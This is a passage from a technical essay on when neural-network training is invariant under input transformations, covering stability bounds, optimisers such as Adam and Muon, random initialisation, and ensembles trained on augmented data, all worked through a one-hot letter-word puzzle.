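The theorem in the paper has σ² instead of σ because it bounds the change in the loss, which adds a factor of σ. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) and *Stability of Tikhonov Regularization* (Rosasco and Poggio, 2011) derive the replacement bound directly and get the same constant.

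*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) has a version of the bound for removing many examples at once. It allows another check when τ is its own inverse, like a swap or a reversal. Deleting the k unmatched examples leaves invariant data, so w and τ(w) have equal ratings. Putting the examples back changes each rating by at most kσκ²/(2λm), so the two ratings differ by at most kσκ²/(λm), as before.

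For squared error and ratings between 0 and B, the safe choice is σ = 2B(1 + κ/√λ). Bousquet and Elisseeff use σ = 2B, which is correct if the predictions also stay between 0 and B, but ridge regression does not guarantee that. Mohri and Rostamizadeh correct an error about the maximum loss in the same application, but they keep 2B. The safe value follows from a bound proved in both papers, that no prediction exceeds κB/√λ in size.

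A larger version of the ridge example illustrates the bound. It has 500 copies of AA and 500 of BB, all with rating 1, and a single AB with rating 0. Then m = 1001, k = 1 under reversal, B = 1, and κ² = 2 because every word has inner product 2 with itself. The ridge example sums the errors instead of averaging them, so its penalty corresponds to λm.

| Penalty (λm) | Rating of AB | Rating of BA | Actual gap | Bound with safe σ |
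|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 1.498 | 0.999 | 183 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 1.079 | 0.180 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| 1000 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

With a penalty of 1, one example in 1,001 creates a gap of almost 1, so nearly invariant data do not guarantee nearly equal ratings. With a penalty of 10, the gap is modest, but the bound is too loose to show it. With a penalty of 100, the bound is informative. All the predictions then lie between 0 and 1, so σ = 2 is enough and the bound improves to 0.04. The tightest bound comes with a penalty so heavy that the model rates AA and BB at only about 0.5.

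If ratings and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once it reaches 1. It equals σκ²/λ times k/m, the share of unmatched examples, so it depends on the size of this share relative to λ. For the source that produces AB and BA equally often, k grows only like √m, so with λ fixed the bound shrinks like 1/√m. In a collection of photographs, hardly any picture has its exact mirror image, so k/m is close to 1 and the bound is useless at ordinary penalties. More data also do not help if λ falls as fast as 1/m, and Rosasco and Poggio warn that such bounds become trivial when λ shrinks too quickly.

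Without a penalty, there is no bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that algorithms that only minimise training error are not stable in their sense, and they find only a trivial worst-case guarantee for nearest-neighbour methods, which rate an input by the ratings of the closest training examples. Their theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, because training them does not minimise a convex function of this kind. When the bound is missing or trivial, the size of the gap is unknown, but the identity still gives a way to measure it, by training once on D and once on τ(D) and comparing the two ratings of τ(w).

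## Which maps leave a training procedure unchanged

The other premise, L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), is about the learner. For many models, a little algebra shows whether it holds for all data sets and inputs, because the input enters the calculation in only one place.

### Absorbing the map into the first matrix

A feedforward network begins by multiplying the input vector w by a matrix of trained weights, C. Brugiapaglia and colleagues write any model of this kind as

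r = f(B, Cw)

where B contains all the other trained parameters. In a three-layer network, C is the first weight matrix, and B contains the two later ones and the three bias vectors. Activation functions and later layers are part of f, and the argument holds whatever f does. A network that also copies the raw input into a later layer does not have this form, unless it multiplies the copy by a trained matrix. In that case one can stack the two matrices and call the result C.

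Let τ be linear and invertible, so that τ(w) = Tw for some invertible matrix T. Since C(Tw) = (CT)w, a model with first matrix C gives Tw the same rating that a model with first matrix CT gives w. If F(D; B, C) is the training error on D, it follows that

F(τ(D); B, C) = F(D; B, CT)

For the swap of final Y and Z under one-hot encoding, CT is C with its last two columns exchanged. A learner could fully compensate for the swap by exchanging those columns, but whether it does depends on how its training procedure chooses C.

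### Best fits, with and without a penalty

Suppose first that training finds the unique pair (B̂, Ĉ) with the lowest error on D. Then (B̂, ĈT⁻¹) has the lowest error on τ(D), and it gives Tw the rating f(B̂, ĈT⁻¹Tw) = f(B̂, Ĉw). The learner is therefore invariant under every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some coordinates.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues concede that uniqueness is a very strong assumption. With cross-entropy, a common measure of error for yes-or-no ratings, there may be no minimum, because ever larger parameters keep lowering the error. In the puzzle, uniqueness fails for a more basic reason. The eight words span only 7 of the 52 dimensions, so many directions are perpendicular to all the training inputs, and adding a multiple of any of them to a row of C changes no training rating. If the training inputs spanned the whole space, the only linear map that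 left each of them in place would be the identity.

So this first result can be informative only for data fixed by balance. Brugiapaglia and colleagues also apply it to the puzzle with letters encoded as arbitrary linearly independent vectors, provided training finds the unique minimum. That condition cannot hold when Y and Z are absent from the data.

A penalty on C removes this freedom to choose among equally good fits, but it also restricts the maps. The same proof works if the penalty is equal for C and CT, and for the squared (ℓ2) penalty this is true of every orthogonal T:

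‖CT‖² = tr(CTTᵀCᵀ) = tr(CCᵀ) = ‖C‖²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and TTᵀ is the identity because T is orthogonal. The absolute-value (ℓ1) penalty is equal for C and CT when T is a signed permutation, but not for rotations in general. The penalty on the other parameters, B, can take any form. (The theorem still assumes a unique minimum, which networks with interchangeable hidden units lack. This is harmless if all the minima give the same ratings.)

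To see the difference, we can train a linear model with two weights on the single input (1, 0) with rating 1, using squared error and a penalty of strength 0.8, and then use it to rate the unseen input (0, 1). We then rotate both inputs with the orthogonal matrix whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and train again.

| Penalty | Training input, before and after rotation | Unseen input, before and after rotation |
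|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0 and 0 |
| Absolute value | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0 and 0.375 |

The absolute-value penalty tends to set weights to exactly 0. After the rotation, the fit with the smallest penalty uses only the second weight, which also affects the prediction for the unseen input.

### Stochastic gradient descent, step by step

Training a network rarely finds an exact minimum, so Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove invariance for stochastic gradient descent itself. The proof is easiest to follow by comparing two runs. The first trains on D and has parameters Bᵢ and Cᵢ after i steps. The second trains on τ(D), with the same step sizes η and the images of the same batches under τ, and has parameters B′ᵢ and C′ᵢ. The claim is that if T is orthogonal (T⁻¹ = Tᵀ), then B′ᵢ = Bᵢ and C′ᵢT = Cᵢ at every step.

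1. *Start.* Let B′₀ = B₀ and C′₀ = C₀Tᵀ. Then C′₀T = C₀.
2. *Gradient.* Suppose the claim holds after i steps. The first layer's outputs are then the same in both runs, so the gradients for B are equal too. Each training example contributes a column of error signals times the input written as a row, ewᵀ, to the gradient for C. In the second run this becomes e(Tw)ᵀ = ewᵀTᵀ. So if the first run has gradient G, the second has GTᵀ. (A squared penalty adds a multiple of C to the first gradient and the same multiple of C′ = CTᵀ to the second, so the rule still holds.)
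3. *Update.* The second run moves to C′ᵢ₊₁ = C′ᵢ − ηGTᵀ. Multiplying by T gives C′ᵢ₊₁T = Cᵢ − ηGTᵀT = Cᵢ − ηG = Cᵢ₊₁, so the claim also holds after i + 1 steps.
4. *Rating.* When training stops after k steps, the second model gives Tw the rating f(Bₖ, C′ₖTw) = f(Bₖ, Cₖw), which is the first model's rating of w.

The third step requires T to be orthogonal, so that TᵀT is the identity and drops out. If T instead doubles the first coordinate, the first diagonal entry of TᵀT is 4. The second run then in effect trains the weights on that coordinate four times as fast, and the two runs no longer match.

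In practice, each run draws its starting values separately, so the proof requires C₀Tᵀ to have the same distribution as C₀, and B₀ to be independent of C₀. Independent normal entries with mean 0 and equal variance satisfy the first condition for every orthogonal T, because their joint density depends only on the sum of their squares, which T does not change. When both conditions hold, the ratings in the two runs have the same distribution. They are exactly equal if C starts at zero and the other random choices are the same.

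*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) illustrates the same idea with two people who solve one regression problem in different coordinate systems. If both use gradient descent from the same initial function, they make the same predictions. The argument still holds with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, because every term in the sum has the same factor Tᵀ. It also holds if training shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, because T preserves lengths.

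Only the optimiser for C, the rule that turns its gradients into updates, has to respect the map. The gradients for B are the same in both runs, so any optimiser would work for B.

### Why Adam keeps only signed permutations

According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), the most common optimisers for training large language models are versions of Adam. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. At each step, it moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight with a steady gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate each step, however small the gradient is.

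Suppose a unit has two weights and its first gradient is (5, 0). The rotation from the penalty example turns this gradient into (3, 4). Gradient descent takes steps proportional to these gradients, so its steps are related by the same rotation. Adam's first step has size η in every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, so its two steps are (η, 0) and (η, η), apart from their sign. Rotating (η, 0) gives (0.6η, 0.8η) instead of (η, η), so Adam's steps are not related by the rotation. If the unit is linear, the rotated run's rating of the perpendicular input (−0.8, 0.6) changes by 0.2η, while the original run's rating of the corresponding input, (0, 1), does not change.

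*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the failure to squaring, since rotating a vector and then squaring its entries gives a different result from squaring first and then rotating. Signed permutations avoid the problem because entries can be reordered before or after squaring with the same result, and squaring removes the signs. Brugiapaglia and colleagues use this to extend the induction to Adam. In the second run, the averages of the gradient are reordered with their signs flipped, and the averages of the squares are only reordered, so their ratio changes exactly as C must. The one-hot swap of final Y and Z is a permutation, so Adam is invariant under it as long as the starting values are invariant too.

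The formula in their proof is undefined in one case that matters for this puzzle. If a letter never occurs in training and there is no penalty, both averages for its weights are 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Software adds a small constant to every denominator, which makes the step 0. The constant is the same for all weights, so the proof still holds.

Penalties also behave differently under Adam. If the error includes the squared penalty, that penalty is the only source of gradient for an unseen letter's weights. Adam scales up even a tiny gradient, so these weights shrink towards 0 by about the learning rate at each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes in general terms how Adam applies the penalty unevenly, and recommends AdamW, a variant that shrinks every weight by the same fraction. Signed permutations leave both versions unchanged.

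An optimizer can adapt its step size and still respect every rotation. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove this for AdaSGD, a variant of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number. They say that Adam itself respects only permutations, but it also respects sign flips.

Singh proves that an update rule using only the current gradient G respects every orthogonal map exactly when its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H(GGᵀ) is a matrix calculated from GGᵀ alone. The proof is for models that multiply two trained matrices together, but rotating the inputs has the same effect on the gradient for C. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor all rescale individual weights, so they do not respect rotations.

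Each row of the update H(GGᵀ)G is a combination of rows of G, which are combinations of training inputs. The update therefore never changes C in a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. Adam can change C in such a direction, as the example with (η, η) shows, unless the encoding reserves separate coordinates for the unseen symbols.

### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. It averages past gradients into a matrix M and replaces M with its *polar factor*. If M = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ contains the positive singular values, then the polar factor is

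UVᵀ = (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M

The polar factor UVᵀ equals (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M, where the power applies only to the nonzero eigenvalues if MMᵀ is not invertible. Mapping the inputs by an orthogonal T turns M into MTᵀ. Since MTᵀTMᵀ = MMᵀ, the factor (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) does not change, and the new polar factor is UVᵀTᵀ. The update gains a factor Tᵀ on the right, as in gradient descent, so the same induction works. Muon approximates the polar factor by repeatedly combining X, (XXᵀ)X and (XXᵀ)²X, starting from a rescaled M. Singh points out that this approximation preserves the rotation symmetry exactly, even after only a few repetitions.

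Shampoo and SOAP also use the matrix R, a running sum or average of GᵀG. The map turns R into TRTᵀ, so the eigenvectors of R rotate with the inputs. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by negative powers of R and of the corresponding matrix for the outputs, and the factors of T cancel as before. SOAP writes the gradient in the eigenvectors of both matrices, applies an Adam-style update there and rotates the result back. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the gradient has the same entries in those coordinates before and after the map, apart from order and signs. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) prove in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that Shampoo and SOAP are invariant under rotations of the data.

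Which maps leave training unchanged depends on which side of the matrix the optimiser rotates. *ARO* (2026) discusses a simplified SOAP that uses only one of the two rotations. If that rotation acts on the layer's outputs, the Adam-style update still depends on the input coordinates, and only signed permutations of those coordinates leave training unchanged.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Muon as a replacement for Adam in hidden-layer matrices. If engineers keep Adam for the matrix that receives the input, only signed permutations of the input are guaranteed to leave the whole network's training procedure unchanged.

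### Starting values, scaling and whitening

Many programs draw the initial weights uniformly from an interval such as −1 to 1. The weights (0.9, 0.9) are then possible, but rotating them by 45° gives (1.27, 0), which is not. The distribution is therefore unchanged by signed permutations but not by rotations in general, as *Do Words Matter?* (2026) also notes. The departure from rotational symmetry is modest. If the weights are independent with mean 0 and equal variance, a unit's initial value has the same mean and variance for all inputs of the same length, and only the shape of its distribution depends on the input's coordinates. Among distributions with independent entries, only the normal distribution with mean 0 is exactly symmetric under all rotations.

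*Per-feature standardisation* subtracts each feature's training mean and divides by its standard deviation. This cancels any earlier shift or positive rescaling of a single feature, so the learner gains invariance under those maps. Standardisation also commutes with signed permutations, but it destroys invariance under rotations. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations 1 and 10, standardising them turns a long, thin cloud of points into a round one. If the cloud is first rotated by 45°, both features have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so standardising shrinks the cloud equally in both directions and leaves it long and thin. A feature that is always 0 in training has standard deviation 0 and needs a special rule, but any rule that treats all such features alike preserves invariance under swapping Y and Z.

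*Whitening* goes further and also removes correlations. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ now stands for the covariance matrix of the training inputs. A map T turns Σ into TΣTᵀ, and a short calculation shows that the old and new whitened inputs differ only by the matrix

Q = (TΣTᵀ)^(−1/2) T Σ^(1/2)

which is orthogonal because QQᵀ is the identity. So whitening followed by any learner that is invariant under orthogonal maps is invariant under all invertible linear maps.

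*Newton's method*, the basic second-order method, has the same property for a different reason. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, H. For one row of C, written as a column, the map turns the gradient g into Tg and H into THTᵀ. The new step is

(THTᵀ)⁻¹Tg = (Tᵀ)⁻¹H⁻¹g

which is exactly the change that absorbing T requires. Li and colleagues list Newton's method as invariant under every invertible linear map if the first layer starts at zero and there is no penalty.

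Whitening and Newton's method both need an invertible matrix. The puzzle's eight words don't give one, because their covariance matrix Σ has rank 6 in 52 dimensions. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity, δI, before inverting. But T(Σ + δI)Tᵀ equals TΣTᵀ + δI only if T is orthogonal, so the guarantee again holds only for orthogonal maps.

### Neighbours, trees and convolutions

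Nearest-neighbour methods, which have no matrix C, depend on the inputs only through distances. With Euclidean distance, they are invariant under orthogonal maps, shifts and uniform scaling. With the sum of absolute differences as the distance, they are still invariant under signed permutations but not under rotations in general. Under one-hot encoding, YY and YZ are both at Euclidean distance 2 from all eight training words, so a method that averages over ties rates both at 1/2.

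A standard decision tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether feature 3 is above 0.5. Reordering the features only renumbers the tests, and reversing or rescaling a feature only moves the threshold. A rotation mixes features, so a boundary that took one test may then take many, forming a staircase. Even a nonlinear rescaling that preserves the order of values leads to the same division of the training data. It can still move an unseen input across a threshold, because thresholds sit at midpoints between training values and the rescaling need not map midpoints to midpoints.

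In the puzzle, no first split improves the tree's predictions, because single letters carry no information about the answer. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines the tree. Always picking the lowest-numbered feature breaks invariance under some permutations, and picking at random restores it in distribution. YY and YZ still end up in the same leaf. They differ only in whether they end in Y or Z, and the tree never splits on those features because they don't divide the training words.

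In a convolutional network, C repeats the weights of a small filter at every position. The network can absorb a map T only if CT has the same repeating pattern, up to changes that the later layers can absorb. An arbitrary shuffle of the pixels destroys this pattern. Reversing the sign of every pixel preserves it, because the network can reverse the sign of its filters. Rotating the colour values in the same way at every pixel also preserves it. A mirror reflection requires reversed filters, and the later layers must absorb the mirrored output, which further convolutions and a final average over positions can do. Li and colleagues use this difference between convolutional and fully connected networks to prove that the two need different numbers of examples. Recurrent networks, which reuse C for both letters, need a separate theorem.

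### How much the coordinate basis matters in practice

DePavia and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the premise for Adam under rotations. They trained small two-layer networks to separate two classes of points in the plane. One class formed a single cluster and the other formed two, so the best boundary was curved. Adam learned a curved boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. When they rotated the data by π/32, less than 6°, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. Their proof covers a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients, but their experiments show the same change with full Adam. They chose a task in which the axes matter a great deal, so the result shows how badly invariance can fail, and the usual effect may be much smaller.

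Experiments on ordinary tasks show a milder effect. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, rotated the space of weights in which Adam takes its steps. Random rotations of all the weights together slowed the training of GPT-2, a small language model, by 16% and an image transformer by 96%. But rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same unit caused no significant slowdown. Rotating the inputs mixes exactly these weights, although in the same way for every unit. However, Maes and colleagues measured training speed, and two equally fast runs can still rate unseen inputs differently.

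Singh's experiments separate these two effects. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start but stored some internal weights in rotated coordinates. With plain gradient descent, the copies continued to match up to rounding error. With Adam, they differed from the first step, and by the end of training the matrix that determines which tokens attend to which differed by 56%. Singh also trained pairs of LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices for an existing model, on text. Adam again made the pairs differ, but their errors on new text remained nearly equal. So the choice of coordinates can influence which solution Adam finds without much affecting how good it is.

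Smaller steps do not necessarily remove this dependence. Singh used both Adam and gradient descent to reconstruct missing values in satellite and aerial images. Even at very small step sizes, the distance between Adam's solutions and those of gradient descent remained hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs.

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a matrix that plays the role of C. An image transformer cuts a picture into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch by trained weights. Pixel values rarely average to zero, so the gradients of these weights share a common part, and Adam tends to move all 256 weights in the same direction. In a basis of cosine waves, a single coefficient represents the average of the weights. An Adam step in the pixel basis can in principle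 move that average up to 16 times as far as a step in the cosine basis, and the measured ratio was 12.5 to 15.7 in three widely used models. Despite this large effect on individual steps, storing the weights in the cosine basis raised one model's accuracy on the ImageNet test by only 0.43 percentage points.

In large language models, the clearest sign that the basis matters is that a few coordinates take extreme values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found 20 to 60 of these coordinates among 1,280 in a typical layer. They ruled out the model's normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They suspected the Adam optimiser but did not prove it was responsible. *S2D* (2026) reviews further evidence for Adam as the cause, including much less extreme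 values in models trained with stochastic gradient descent.

Extreme values make it harder to store a model's numbers with few bits. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore used Muon to remove the special role of the coordinate axes, and also made two changes to the model. Muon is also spreading because of its speed, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

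Adam's dependence on the basis does not help with the one-hot puzzle, because permuting the input coordinates leaves training unchanged under Adam, Muon and gradient descent. The dependence matters when symbols share coordinates, or when inputs are measurements such as pixel values.

The table lists the maps that each choice preserves. Training a network preserves at least the maps that its optimiser, penalty and initialisation all preserve. For example, gradient descent with normally distributed initial weights and an absolute-value penalty preserves signed permutations. Standardisation and whitening come first and change which map reaches the rest of the procedure. If a map is not guaranteed to be preserved, the ratings may still happen to agree.

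| Training choice | Maps that survive | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unique best fit, no penalty | All invertible linear maps | Training inputs span the space |
| Squared penalty on C | Orthogonal | None |
| Absolute-value penalty on C | Signed permutations | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum | Orthogonal | Step sizes do not depend on the coordinates |
| Adam, AdamW, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion, Adafactor | Signed permutations | Same settings for all weights in C |
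| AdaSGD, Muon, Shampoo | Orthogonal | The optimiser also trains C |
| SOAP | Orthogonal | Rotation on the input side, distinct eigenvalues |
| Newton's method | All invertible linear maps | C starts at zero, invertible second derivatives |
| Independent normal start | Orthogonal | Mean 0, equal variances |
| Independent uniform start | Signed permutations | Same interval for all weights, centred on 0 |
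| Per-feature standardisation | Signed permutations, rescaling and shifts of single features | The later learner keeps signed permutations |
| Whitening | All invertible linear maps, shifts | Invertible covariance, the later learner keeps orthogonal maps |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | Orthogonal, shifts, uniform rescaling | Ties do not depend on the coordinates |
| Axis-aligned decision tree | Signed permutations, rescaling and shifts of single features | Midpoint thresholds, ties do not depend on feature order |
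| Convolution with gradient descent | Sign reversal of all pixels, the same rotation of colours at every pixel | Independent normal start |

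## Random training: equal on average, not in every run

Most networks start from random weights, so the premise L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w) almost never holds exactly. In the puzzle, D and τ(D) are the same eight words, so the premise requires one run's rating of YZ to equal another run's rating of YY, even though the two runs started from different weights. Fixing the random seed does not help, because it makes the two runs identical. The premise then requires that one run to rate YY and YZ alike, which it usually does not.

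Two gradient-descent runs match exactly if we also apply the map to the starting weights, as DePavia and colleagues note for rotations. In the puzzle, this means swapping columns 51 and 52 of the first weight matrix C, which correspond to a final Y and a final Z. Nobody does this in practice, but a random start makes the swapped weights exactly as likely as the original ones, which is enough for a statistical version of the theorem.

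### Equal averages and equal distributions

Tupper and Shahriari repaired the theorem by taking expected values, written E, on both sides of the premise. An expected value is roughly the average over a very large number of runs. If E L(τ(D), τ(w)) = E L(D, w) and τ(D) = D, the same one-line proof gives

E L(D, τ(w)) = E L(D, w)

For this reason they trained each network 40 times and compared the average scores for YY and YZ instead of their scores in a single run.

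A learner can do better than chance at telling YY from YZ even when its average ratings for them are equal. Suppose it rates YY at 0.6 in every run, and rates YZ at 1 in 60% of runs and at 0 in the rest, so both average 0.6. If a rating above 0.5 means "good", the learner correctly calls YY good in every run and correctly calls YZ bad in 40% of runs, so 70% of its answers are correct.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues rule this out by proving equality in distribution for the procedures they study. The ratings of YY and YZ then have the same chance of exceeding any threshold. If the learner rates YY good with probability p, it also rates YZ good with probability p. It is therefore right about YY with probability p and about YZ with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets exactly one of the two words right, whatever the threshold.

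The weaker version is useful because it covers some learners that the stronger one doesn't. One example is a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, with initial weights drawn from a uniform distribution centred on 0. Rotating all the inputs can change the distribution of the model's ratings but not their average, which equals the rating the model would give if every weight had started at zero.

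### How often YY beats YZ

Neither result so far settles which of the two words gets the higher rating within one run. Suppose the rating of YY is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each in a third of runs, and the rating of YZ depends on it as follows:

| Rating of YY | Rating of YZ in the same run |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |

YZ's rating also takes each value in a third of runs, so the two ratings have the same distribution. Yet YY's rating is higher than YZ's in two runs out of three. With 100 evenly spaced values instead of three, the same construction makes YY's rating higher in 99% of runs. It can't be higher in every run, because its average would then be higher than YZ's.

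Excluding such cases requires the joint distribution of the two ratings, meaning how they vary together. Brugiapaglia and colleagues state their theorem for one input at a time, but their proof by induction tracks all the trained parameters together, so it covers the ratings of all inputs at once. If F(w) is the rating of w in a given run, then the whole function F has the same distribution as the function that maps each w to F(τ(w)). Since τ exchanges YY and YZ, the pair (F(YY), F(YZ)) has the same distribution as the pair (F(YZ), F(YY)). Apart from ties, YY therefore gets the higher rating in half of all runs.

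This step requires τ to be its own inverse, as a swap is. A learner could behave as in the table if its only symmetry were a cycle that turns a final X into Y, Y into Z and Z into X. Networks with one-hot encoding and the usual random starts cannot, because they are symmetric under every rearrangement of the unseen letters, including swaps. Among the 22 words that consist of Y followed by an unseen letter, YY is equally likely to take any rank, so it comes first in about one run in 22.

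Chance results vary a lot in small experiments. In 40 runs, YY should beat YZ about 20 times, but anything from 14 to 26 wins would be unsurprising.

### Weights that training never changes

As Marcus pointed out, the data never change the weights of an input that is always 0 in training. Columns 51 and 52 hold such weights, and they produce the difference between YY and YZ in a single run, because the first layer's outputs for the two words differ by column 51 minus column 52. Without a penalty, both columns keep their random starting values throughout training.

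These columns also give a direct proof that ranking is at chance. Each run has a twin that starts with the two columns swapped and is otherwise identical. The training words never use either column, so all the other weights develop the same way in both runs. The twin therefore gives YY the rating that the original gave YZ, and vice versa. Since both starts are equally likely, a run is as likely to rate YY above YZ as below it.

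In a linear model, the difference between the ratings of YY and YZ is the difference between two random numbers, one for a final Y and one for a final Z. The ending with the larger number gets the higher rating, so chance determines the order before training begins. The same two numbers determine the order of ZY and ZZ, so a model that ranks YY above YZ must also rank ZY above ZZ. Either way, the model gets exactly half of such comparisons right in every run.

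A penalty makes these leftover differences smaller. Adding λ‖C‖² to the error adds 2λC to the gradient, so gradient descent with step size η multiplies every unused weight by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained their feedforward networks for 5,000 steps with η = 0.025, from starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.05. They report no penalty, so the values of λ below are illustrative. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the ratings of YY and YZ in a linear model trained with these settings.

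| Penalty λ | Factor per step | Share left after 5,000 steps | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 78% | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 8% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | about 10⁻⁹% | about 10⁻¹² |

With λ = 0.01, the unused weights halve about every 1,400 steps, and each run comes close to the exact tie that the original theorem predicts. A larger penalty also shrinks the weights that fit the training words, which limits how far it can be raised. Shrinking both unused weights by the same factor never changes which is larger, so a ranking test would still put one rating above the other in nearly every run, even where the two agree to several decimal places.

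Averaging over other kinds of randomness does not replace averaging over starting weights. If 40 runs share their starting weights and differ only in batch order, all 40 contain the same two unused columns. Their average rating can then favour YY or YZ, however many such runs we average.

### Augmented data and the average of many networks

Equal average ratings are a failure in the puzzle, but they are an advantage when the map leaves the correct answer unchanged, as when it rotates a microscope image of tissue. An engineer can then make the data invariant by *full augmentation*, which applies every map in a group to every training example and adds the results to the data, each with the original example's rating. An *ensemble* averages the ratings of many networks that started from different random weights. If the learner is invariant on average, an infinitely large ensemble trained on fully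 augmented data gives w and τ(w) the same rating.

This holds for every input w, including inputs unlike anything in training, because the ensemble's invariance comes from the symmetry of its random initializations. A single network that fits augmented data well gives similar outputs for rotated copies of its training images, but that fit alone does not guarantee the same for other images.

In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved such a result for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. In that limit, the average trained network is a kernel method that uses the neural tangent kernel. For a fully connected network, the proof has three steps.

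1. The kernel value of two inputs stays the same when one rotates both. Rotating w alone therefore has the same effect as rotating every training input the other way.
2. Augmented data contain all rotated copies of each input, so rotating the training inputs only reorders them.
3. Rotated copies of one training input have the same rating, and they also have the same weight in the kernel method's weighted sum. Reordering them leaves the sum unchanged.

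The result holds after any amount of training. Before training it is trivial, because the average rating is 0 for every input. The full theorem also covers convolutional networks and outputs that should rotate with the input, such as an outline drawn around an object.

For a fully connected network with smooth activation functions and normally distributed starting weights, the average ratings are equal at any width, not only in the limit of infinite width. A quarter turn of an image only reorders its pixels, so it is an orthogonal map, and the theorem of Brugiapaglia and colleagues about gradient descent applies. Gerken and Kessel do not cite that work, and the two lines of research seem to have developed separately.

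Real ensembles are finite. Gerken and Kessel give a bound on the number of members, M, that brings the ensemble's rating of one input within δ of the infinite average with probability 1 − ε:

M > −(2Σ/δ²) ln(√π ε)

Here Σ is the variance of a single member's rating. If members' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 (Σ = 0.04), 78 networks are enough for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05. Halving δ requires four times as many.

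Gerken and Kessel first experimented with the Ising model, a simple physical model of a magnet, on a 5 × 5 grid of spins that each point up or down. A quarter turn of the grid leaves its energy unchanged. They trained fully connected networks to predict the energy, using all four rotations of each training grid, and then tested the networks on random grids whose entries were typically about 20 in size, instead of 1 as in training. The predictions of single networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. Averaging M independent runs should shrink such variation by a factor of √M. The largest ensembles had 10,000 members, so averaging should reduce 82% to 0.82%, which accounts for the improvement almost exactly.

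In a second experiment, they trained ensembles of 100 convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. For each digit, they counted how many rotated versions received the same class as the upright one, including the upright one itself. For comparison, they also tested a network built to respect rotations and one that first turns each image to a standard orientation.

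| Rotations in the group | Single augmented network | Ensemble | Built to respect rotations | Standard orientation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 7.72 | 7.71 | 7.45 |
| 16 | 12.77 | 15.24 | 15.08 | 12.41 |

The purpose-built network falls short of the perfect scores of 8 and 16 because rotating a pixel image by less than a quarter turn blurs it slightly. The ensemble matches it in those two cases but does worse with four rotations, where the built-in symmetry is exact. These counts measure only consistency, since a digit has no correct class among types of clothing. A network that labeled every digit a shirt would get a perfect score.

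The group of rotations by any angle is infinite, so augmentation cannot include every rotation. Gerken and Kessel show that the resulting error is at most the largest distance from any rotation to the nearest one used in training, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. After training with 16 rotations, more than 90% of randomly chosen rotations left the ensemble's prediction unchanged. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) adapts this argument to reinforcement learning from recorded data, again for ensembles trained on data augmented with only part of a group.

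An ensemble respects whatever symmetry the augmentation contains, whether or not it suits the task. Augmenting handwritten digits with half turns forces a large ensemble to treat a 6 and an upside-down 6 alike, although most people would read the second as a 9. An ensemble would not help with YY and YZ either, because single runs treat the two words differently only by chance, and averaging removes the difference.

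### Ordinary widths and a condition on the architecture

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, dropped the assumption of infinite width for a much broader range of networks. Their theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation, where each batch gets freshly drawn rotations. This is closer to normal practice than Gerken and Kessel's setting, where the training set is fixed.

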